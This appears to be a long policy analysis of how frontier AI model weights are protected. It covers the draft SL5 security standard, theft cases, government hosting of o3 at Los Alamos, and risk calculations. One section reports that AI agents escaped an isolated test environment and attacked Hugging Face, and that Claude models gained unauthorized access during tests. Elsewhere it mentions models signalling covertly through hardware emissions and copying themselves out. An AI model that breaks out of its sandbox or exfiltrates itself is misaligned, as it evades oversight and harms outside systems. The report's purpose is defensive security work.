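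The supply-chain rules require companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect critical hardware for tampering, test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and hold subcontractors to the same requirements. Companies must also screen incoming data, because text in a training set could carry a hidden attack on the model. The task force admits that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks if a capable adversary designs them.

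### What the design takes from classified facilities

Most of the physical rules come from government practice, with changes where a company has no access to government powers.

| SL5 rule | Government source | What changes for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed rooms with alarms and double doors, and no windows unless safety codes require them | ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive information | The company's own security chief approves the room |
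| Shielding against stray radio and power-line signals | TEMPEST rules | Racks in weight enclaves need shielding of their own |
| Hardened, alarmed conduit for network lines | CNSSI 7003 | The rule covers encrypted traffic too, which ordinary secure rooms may exempt |
| Two encryption devices from different makers in series | NSA's "Rule of Two" | Commercial devices, unless the government supplies NSA-certified ones |
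| Detailed background questionnaire | The government's SF-86 form | Investigators can use only sources a private company may lawfully consult |

The shielded racks have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. The task force wants them because an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly, a risk the original rules didn't address.

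The last row of the table is the weakest part of the design. A company can check someone's criminal record and interview their references, but it can't search counterintelligence files to learn whether a foreign service has approached them. The task force calls its scheme the best feasible private approximation of a clearance and leaves open whether it is good enough without government help. Letting the security chief approve the company's own facility is also weaker than having an outside official approve it, especially when a refusal would delay a product.

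No company is known to meet the draft SL5 standard, and none appears to have claimed to. The draft, version 0.1, covers only the measures that take years to prepare and omits many of the ordinary controls SL5 would also need. The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but current AI chips don't provide all the hardware protection it wants. The task force thanks security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions, but this doesn't mean that either company endorses the draft or plans to adopt it.

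### Thefts, leaks and break-ins

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded hundreds of confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors later counted more than a thousand. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. Ding copied text into a note-taking app and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. At the time, he was negotiating to join one Chinese company and founding another.

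Google discovered the theft in December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

Ding's method of pasting text into a notes app wouldn't work for a terabyte of weights, so his case is more useful as evidence about monitoring. His employer, one of the world's most capable technology companies, didn't stop him from uploading its secrets over nearly a year, and it discovered the theft because of something he did in public. Investigators also didn't notice Wen Ho Lee's copying at Los Alamos until they were investigating him for another reason.

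The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign theft. OpenAI later fired him and disputes his claim that the memo was part of the reason.

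For more than a year, nobody outside OpenAI could have included that breach in a count of incidents, and other companies have the same commercial reasons not to disclose theirs.

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential material about its Grok model before starting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's secrets. The court dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI hadn't alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it. Like Ding's case, these arose from a plan to work for a competitor, a temptation that staff at a weapons laboratory rarely face.

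In both of RAND's examples of leaked weights, the leak came from outside the company that made the model, after the company had shared copies. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 a watermarked copy of a Mistral model leaked, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Meta had distributed its model fairly widely, and Mensch called the leaked Mistral model an old one, so neither company was guarding its copies the way a developer guards an unreleased frontier model.

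A company that rents computing power also depends on its provider's security. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials on Microsoft's cloud. A federal review board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft's data centers at the time, though there is no public sign that the hackers looked for model weights.

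### AI agents that got past isolation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an environment that was supposed to deny them internet access and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off the filters that would normally stop the models from doing so. Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the models apparently expected to find the test's answers at Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

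OpenAI had published its governance framework about six weeks earlier. Among its defenses against insider threats, it listed running models in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, "with restricted egress by default", meaning that outgoing connections are blocked unless someone allows them. OpenAI therefore knew about this risk and had a control for it when the failure happened.

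Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models could reach the internet because the outside company running the test environment had misconfigured it. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Claude internet access, so that case concerns the model's behavior rather than a failure of isolation.

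These failures involved networks that restricted the internet connection but did not remove it. A model couldn't have reached another company's servers without a connection. The incidents are therefore good evidence against relying on software rules to isolate a capable model, but much weaker evidence against a true air gap. Software isolation depends on every setting being right, including settings at suppliers, and settings are changed more often in larger systems.

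Detection was also slow. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A thief with a fast connection could copy a set of weights in hours.

There is no public report that any weights left OpenAI or Anthropic in these incidents. An agent's sandbox usually contains its tools, while the model runs on other servers, so an agent that gets out of the sandbox hasn't necessarily reached its own weights. But keeping weights in and keeping agents in both require control of outgoing traffic. The SL5 task force counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and has left specific defenses against this for a later version.

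OpenAI responded by changing its security as well as its testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said the incident had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers of Astra, its next model, which addresses the kind of failure Anthropic had. Nobody outside the company has yet reported how well the changes work.

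### Why companies don't disconnect

Strict isolation slows nearly everything an AI company does, including its own research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of its two strongest models for coding and other work. They can do this through an interface that never shows them the weights, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it was building research tools that work this way. Some researchers and engineers need more direct access, either to study a model's inner workings by reading its activations or to debug crashes during training. Under the SL5 rules, neither group could type commands into the machine that holds the weights.

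The hardware also needs people near it. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and attributed most of them to hardware. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have:

(419 ÷ 54) × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day

Software could fix many of these problems without a visit. For the rest, the company would need to send in two of its most heavily vetted employees or have one escort a technician. A company that rents its data centers would first need the owner's agreement, and would then have to vet the owner's staff as well.

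Models also change constantly. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training so they can restart after a crash, and they train many versions they never release. Anthropic described the unreleased Model 2 as one of "many different exploratory versions." Each version is a new file to track, and any accompanying software would have to be tested and signed before entering an enclave. Los Alamos National Laboratory can avoid much of this because it runs a finished model that someone else trained.

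Serving the public is the hardest part to reconcile with isolation. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot each week and each receives 10,000 characters of answers. At one byte per character, the company sends out:

10⁸ users × 10⁴ bytes = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte a week

A public AI service can send its customers as much data in a week as the model's weights contain. A limit on outgoing data high enough to serve them would therefore let a thief who used all of the allowed traffic copy the model in a week. A thief who had to hide in 1% of the traffic would need about two years. For a public service, the limit is useful only if the company can also detect a small amount of unusual traffic, which is the purpose of the proposed checks on inference.

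Companies also want to be close to customers and have spare capacity if a site fails, so they keep copies of the same weights in many places. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Each additional site brings more administrators and suppliers. An intruder needs only one copy and will presumably look for the least protected.

The SL5 task force partly avoids this problem by designing its network for development and internal use. It mainly considers a company close to automating AI research, where it expects a model to be worth more inside the company than as a product. A developer could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centers. But customers will pay most for the strongest models, so a company that kept its best model internal would give up revenue that a competitor could take.

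Strong security may not be worth its cost for every model. Schneier thinks US companies are only a few months ahead of openly available models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3. If so, even perfect security for a set of weights would protect only a few months' advantage. That seems a good reason not to spend heavily on guarding an older model that already has open rivals. The argument is weaker for a model that could speed up AI research, since a few months of faster progress might be very valuable.

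Because running SL5 every day is costly, the task force wants companies only to prepare for it now. They would build the facilities and order the right chips, so that they could switch to full isolation within six months of deciding to. Chips and buildings take years to get, so this preparation makes sense even for a company that doubts it will ever need the strictest rules. Until the switch, the weights would have only the protection the company already gives them.

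## Does government hosting make theft of the weights more or less likely?

A copy of o3 on an isolated network at Los Alamos is probably harder for a foreign hacker to reach than a copy in a commercial data center, but it is much less clear that it is harder for an employee to steal. OpenAI also kept its own copies when it delivered the weights, so the one at Los Alamos is an additional target. Debates about government hosting often confuse whether a laboratory is more secure than a company's data center with whether a model is safer once a laboratory also has a copy. The laboratory could easily be more secure while the extra copy still increases the overall risk of theft.

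### The case for government hosting

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who warned the company's board about foreign theft, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a startup can't hold off a determined intelligence service. He also argued that the government would end up running the most important AI work from secure facilities. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also argues that companies can't protect their unreleased models alone, but it proposes only that the government work with them, which doesn't require the government to hold the weights.

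The air gap is the laboratory's clearest advantage, because an attacker has to get a person or a device inside Venado before trying anything else. A company that serves the public has to send answers to the internet from machines that use the weights. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that nobody can reliably connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its secrets, including the weights.

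The government can also check its staff against counterintelligence files, which a company can't search. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency came to treat every employee as a possible threat. It required two authorized people to approve sensitive decisions, monitored staff for unusual behavior, and ran independent audits, all of which a company could also do.

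Los Alamos also has armed guards because it works with plutonium. An armed break-in is an unlikely way to steal a model, but the guards make it harder to carry equipment in or out.

Classified threat intelligence may protect the weights better than the guards do. If the NSA learned that a foreign service was exploiting a flaw in a particular network switch, it could tell cleared staff at Los Alamos how it knew and what to look for, but it might be unable to tell an engineer without a clearance anything specific. Gekker and colleagues list sharing classified threat intelligence with AI companies among their priorities for the field, along with public money for security measures that no company could justify commercially.

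Incentives favor the laboratory too. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains why competing companies may underinvest in security. He points out that a company that tightens security alone slows its research and its products, and that it may suffer no direct harm from a hack the public never learns about. Brundage thinks companies could reduce these problems by investing collectively, so he isn't arguing for government custody. But Los Alamos doesn't have to compete to release a chatbot, and it would have to guard Venado's weapons data even if OpenAI's weights weren't there.

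In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz argues that hosting at a weapons laboratory might deter some adversaries. An intruder in the laboratory's systems who only wants a company's AI secrets might appear to be scouting for a nuclear attack, and the United States might retaliate much harder than it would over ordinary commercial espionage. This gives an attacker a reason to avoid being noticed, but it does little to discourage one who expects to go undetected. Wentz acknowledges that such a misunderstanding could escalate.

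### The case against it

Venado is another site to defend, and unlike most data centers, it is in a laboratory that many foreign governments were trying to get into before language models existed. A spy recruited for warhead data could also take the weights, and an intelligence service that wants the model might recruit an administrator who can also reach weapons files.

Wentz applies a similar argument to the less protected systems around the classified network. Some of the laboratories' AI training, data preparation and collaboration with companies takes place on unclassified machines, and an intrusion there could expose commercial secrets and clues about nuclear work. He also warns that air-gapped networks "are not immune to cyberattacks", and that attackers who find the laboratories too hard to breach will turn to partners with weaker security. For o3, the obvious partner is OpenAI, which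 also holds the weights.

A less familiar weakness of clearances is that the records they generate can be stolen. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken the background investigation records of about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, and US officials blamed China. The records included questionnaires in which people listed their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service with those files can more easily choose whom to approach at a weapons laboratory, but it would have no such file on an AI company's engineer who never applied for a clearance.

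OpenAI also can't monitor Venado for suspicious reads of the weights file, and the laboratory will probably fix software flaws more slowly than a commercial host would. Nor does a security clearance guarantee that staff won't take files. At the laboratory, Wen Ho Lee copied files onto tapes, and the archivist took files home to a trailer.

Governments can fail to protect even the secrets they have every reason to guard. The conference talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft's design, but hackers still took data about it from contractors. In ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, Barnett Koven, a managing director at the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services, describes a "gun-armor race" in classified AI environments. He says the cost of defense grows exponentially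 while the cost of offense grows only linearly. His firm sponsored the episode and sells services to the government, so it has an interest in larger security budgets.

Most arguments for hosting the weights at Los Alamos concern theft by outsiders, and the laboratory is fairly clearly safer than the leading AI companies against remote hackers. The best arguments against hosting them there concern insiders. Neither the companies nor Los Alamos has shown publicly that it could stop a trusted administrator from stealing the weights, so it is unclear which is safer against that threat. An attack through a supplier might work equally well against either, since both depend on commercial chips and software.

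### Moving the weights and adding a copy

Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model from the company in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing it from the laboratory. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate real ones. Suppose also that the two risks are independent. The model stays safe only if neither site loses it:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.01) = 1 − 0.891 = 10.9%

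In this example, the laboratory is ten times as safe as the company, but the weights are still slightly more likely to be stolen than before because the company keeps copies. The government would have cut the risk to 1% only if the company had deleted all its copies after the delivery. The table also includes a case in which the company is the safer host.

| Invented yearly risk | Company alone | Laboratory alone | Both |
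|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safer | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Company safer | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |

The added risk is the laboratory's risk multiplied by the chance that the company keeps the model safe. That comes to 0.9 percentage points when the laboratory is the safer host and 4.95 points when it isn't. Even the smaller increase adds up over time. After three years at the same yearly rates, the chance of a theft is 27.1% if only the company holds the weights and 29.3% if both do.

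So the case for government hosting is much stronger for moving weights to a laboratory than for copying them there. OpenAI couldn't have moved o3, because it was selling access to the model. An unreleased model with no outside customers is a better candidate, and the concern in The Cipher Brief's article is about models of this kind. But OpenAI would have to stop using such a model in its own research, or do that research on the government's network.

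Scientists at the weapons laboratories may also need a copy of o3's weights enough to justify a small extra risk of theft, because they can't type classified data into ChatGPT. The government may gain far more from using o3 than it loses in expected thefts, so a higher chance of theft doesn't settle whether delivering the weights was a good idea.

### When the two risks affect each other

Independence fails if one attack can succeed at both places. Attackers might find a flaw in chip software that OpenAI and Los Alamos both use, or recruit someone who works at both sites. Oddly, this kind of overlap makes the combined figure smaller:

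chance of at least one theft = company's risk + laboratory's risk − chance of both

The combined risk in the first row would be 10% if every theft at the laboratory coincided with one at the company, and 11% if the two never happened in the same year. Overlap therefore hardly matters as long as each site's own risk stays the same.

It matters more if the partnership changes those risks. Attackers tend to look for the easiest copy. If OpenAI hardened its data centers, some of them would turn to Los Alamos, and the laboratory's risk would rise although nothing there had changed. A deal could also help the company. Suppose OpenAI's work with the laboratories brought it warnings from intelligence agencies that cut its own yearly risk from 10% to 9%. The combined risk would then be:

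1 − 0.91 × 0.99 = 9.91%

That is just under the original 10%, so a modest improvement in the company's security would offset the risk added by the extra copy. No improvement at the company could offset it in the second row, where the laboratory's 5% alone exceeds the company's original 1%. The government could also share the warnings without receiving the weights, so an advocate of government hosting has to explain why one should be tied to the other.

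### What an old model is worth to a thief

A thief who took o3's weights when they reached Los Alamos in May 2025 would have had one of the best models in the world. Eighteen months later, the same weights are far less valuable because anyone can download strong models for free. According to CBS News, the Chinese AI company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Moonshot also says K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released more than a year after o3, at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

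The company ran those tests on its own product, and the article doesn't compare K3 with o3. It is still fairly safe to infer that K3 is more capable than o3 at most tasks a thief would care about. A foreign laboratory that can legally run K3 has little reason to risk an agent to steal o3.

Take another invented number, and let the value of stolen weights halve every six months. After 18 months they are worth one-eighth of what they were. The expected loss is the chance of theft multiplied by the value that remains, so even the pessimistic 5% at the laboratory gives:

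5% × 1/8 = 0.625% of a new model's value

A company with only a 1% chance of losing a brand-new model has an expected loss of 1% of that model's value. On these numbers, the old copy at Los Alamos adds less expected harm than that, even if the laboratory is five times as likely to lose its copy. The comparison has to be redone with each delivery, because newer weights make the laboratory a more attractive target. The months of delay that frustrate its scientists therefore also reduce what a thief can gain.

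Stolen o3 weights would still have some value after better models appeared. A foreign intelligence service with the exact weights that nuclear scientists use could study where the model makes mistakes and write technical papers designed to mislead it, hoping that someone would bring them onto the classified network. The weights might also reveal something about OpenAI's methods.

### Weapons data would reverse the decline

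If the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on classified data, the weights might never lose much of their value. Weapons designs from the 1970s are still secret and still useful to a country that wants a bomb. A thief would get a model that has had extra training for weapons work and may reproduce parts of the classified data. The theft would mainly harm the government and the public, while OpenAI would lose a few extra months of secrecy for an aging product.

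The yearly risk then adds up over decades. At 1% a year for 20 years, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The theft of an unmodified copy of o3 would hardly matter in year 20, but the theft of a fine-tuned copy could be as serious then as in year one. Deleting a fine-tuned copy when the laboratory stops using it is therefore much more important. Government hosting of fine-tuned weights also can't be compared with company hosting, because OpenAI couldn't legally keep those weights in its ordinary data centers.

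There is no public evidence that Los Alamos has fine-tuned o3 on classified data, but federal policy encourages laboratories to train models on their own results. CSIS describes a loop in which AI helps design an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, and the new data are used for further training. Congress gave DOE $150 million to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models". Much of the laboratories' data will be unclassified, and Los Alamos could keep any secrets in a separate adapter. But running the same loop on Venado's network would make a commercial model's weights a nuclear secret.

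### Misuse by the lawful holder

Theft means taking a copy without the right to have it. A lawful holder can also do harm with its copy, for example by using the model for work that the license forbids, or for legal purposes that the public would reject if it knew of them. Air gaps and armed guards do not prevent this, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice.

Government custody probably raises this risk, because whoever has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. A laboratory could also remove some of o3's refusals by accident, for instance while training it on materials science. Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in a joint paper on open-weight models that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance (described in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

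The laboratory's own monitors might catch a scientist who misuses o3, but they would have no reason to flag a program that the laboratory's leaders had approved.

Hosting o3 at Los Alamos probably adds little danger. The laboratory already designs nuclear weapons lawfully, and it did so for eight decades without a language model. It has no power to arrest people or police the public. The danger would be larger with a much more capable model at an intelligence agency or a military command.

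### Who should hold so much power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument about that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Davidson and his colleagues argue that capable AI could replace many of those people. They also worry about exclusive access, where a small group has capabilities that nobody else can use or inspect. A copy of the weights that only the executive branch can see is a step in that direction, because the company could no longer notice misuse and object.

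Leaving that check with the company also has problems. Nobody elected OpenAI's executives, and the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's "operational veto" was partly about private people overruling public officials. Company leaders could also misuse a model that runs only on their own servers, and Davidson and his colleagues include them among the possible culprits.

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, thinks a shared project could avoid both problems. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies, at facilities with extensive security controls. He argues that this could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by a technology giant or by one country. Part of his argument is that no company then met even SL3, and that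 companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest security levels.

Hadshar and Davidson reached a different conclusion about centralization in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought merging the leading efforts into one would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. They considered the effect on security unclear, because one project could afford better defenses but rivals might try harder to steal from it.

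Los Alamos fits neither proposal well. The government and a company cooperate there, as Belfield would like, but no ally or second company can inspect what they do. The deal also didn't centralize AI development, because OpenAI went on training and selling its own models. The relevant part of Belfield's proposal is that several parties would share control and could check one another. The only such check announced for Venado is OpenAI's review of use cases, and the review's powers are secret.

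An independent government office could provide another, but the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department division that tests AI models, is in a poor position to do so. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that, according to two former officials, the division's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The division has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year. Closeness to the president seems unlikely to help it object to something the White House wanted, though some people think it could bring the division more influence and money.

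### Data centers built to government standards

Several proposals would change the comparison between a company's data center and a government laboratory. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies that "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports. RAND's SL5 describes roughly the same attacker.

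Progress since then has mostly consisted of directives and plans. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed all 103 of the plan's recommendations in August. It reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to write a roadmap for high-security computing and to create security partnerships with companies. It also found that the plan had not yet produced a completed data center.

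Technical standards are at a similar stage, with several documents in progress but no agreed standard that a buyer could require. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published a first draft of NIST's guidance in July and took comments until 25 September. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, the draft identifies the security gaps between an AI data center and a traditional supercomputer. That comparison is useful for Venado, a supercomputer doing an AI data center's job. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a separate government framework for AI data centers.

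In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examined the existing standards and concluded that the threats to a frontier data center include capable states and "sophisticated insider threats". Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities together. This scope seems right, because better buildings alone wouldn't stop an administrator from stealing the weights.

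Staffing is the problem money is least likely to solve. AI Frontiers notes that, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many might never get a clearance. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, said that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replied that most staff don't need to read a frontier model's weights, so only small groups would have to accept the strictest rules. His answer is convincing for a finished model like o3, which needs administrators far more than researchers.

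A commercial version may arrive sooner. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and Leidos, a defense contractor, plan to run CoreWeave's cloud for US intelligence and defense customers, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). A company would own the computers, but they would sit under government rules in data centers accredited as SCIFs, the sealed facilities where the government handles its most sensitive intelligence. If the contract allowed it, a developer could keep more control over its weights there than OpenAI has at Los Alamos.

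NNSA has also launched a cloud that may process Secret-level nuclear weapons information. The Wilson Center says the cloud supports several projects but that NNSA has published no measures of its use. It isn't known whether any company's weights run there.

### AI sites on federal land

Under DOE's plan to put AI data centers on its own land, the government would mostly be the landlord. At Paducah, a closed uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion complex. The Associated Press's *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) reports that Brookfield was still talking to possible commercial users in August, and that DOE expects construction to end in 2031. A tenant's weights would be stored in a private data center on federal property, outside the classified network, and Triad's administrators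 would not have access to them.

A government site might improve physical security, depending on who controls access, but it does little to prevent theft by employees. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) projects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. If the site ever held frontier weights, somebody would have to vet the permanent staff and check the building for devices planted during construction. There is no sign yet that DOE will require this.

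NNSA has its own project at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government once made materials for nuclear weapons. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that NNSA picked the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a phased lease for a data center with two gigawatts of its own power. DOE is not taking up the proposals it requested for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Army is offering land at nine installations on similar terms, and TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* notes that developers must generate their own electricity.

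These plans have focused far more on electricity than on theft. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* found that nearly every candidate site would need major new power infrastructure, and recommended formal guidelines on who is responsible for security. Until those guidelines exist, a foreign intelligence service could exploit confusion about whether the tenant, the developer or the government is supposed to watch for theft.

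| Proposal | Latest public status | Who would probably hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| High-security centers from the AI Action Plan | Roadmap ordered; standards in draft | Undecided |
| CoreWeave and Leidos classified cloud | Announced July 2026 | A company, under government rules for the building |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Developer chosen; completion expected in 2031 | Private tenants |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Lease under negotiation | Private tenants |
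| Tamper-resistant weight hardware | Research and design proposals | The site, in a form it can't read |

### Hardware that keeps the weights from their holder

A secure weight module would change the comparison most for theft by insiders. The device would store the weights, run the calculations that need them, and never release the file. An administrator could switch it on and off, send it questions, and replace it when it broke, but couldn't copy the weights.

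Nobody sells a device that would clearly stop a state from stealing the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a related design, called FlexHEG, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). It puts a secure processor beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024 they thought one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could then add it to existing chips. Those two years have just ended, and there is no public sign of such a device on Venado.

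The possible gain is large where insiders are the main problem. If a module cut the laboratory's risk in the second row of the table from 5% to 1%, the combined risk would fall from 5.95% to:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

The extra copy would still add to the total, but by about one percentage point instead of five.

The module wouldn't stop the laboratory from misusing the model, because the laboratory could still ask it anything. A developer could build limits into the hardware, such as a list of approved software or a date after which the model stops running. That would restore some of the control that OpenAI gave up when it delivered the weights. It would also give a private company an off switch inside a nuclear weapons laboratory. The government accused Anthropic of having such a switch at the Pentagon but couldn't show that it did. NNSA would have good reason to accept a module that only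 keeps the weights unreadable and to refuse one with an expiry date.
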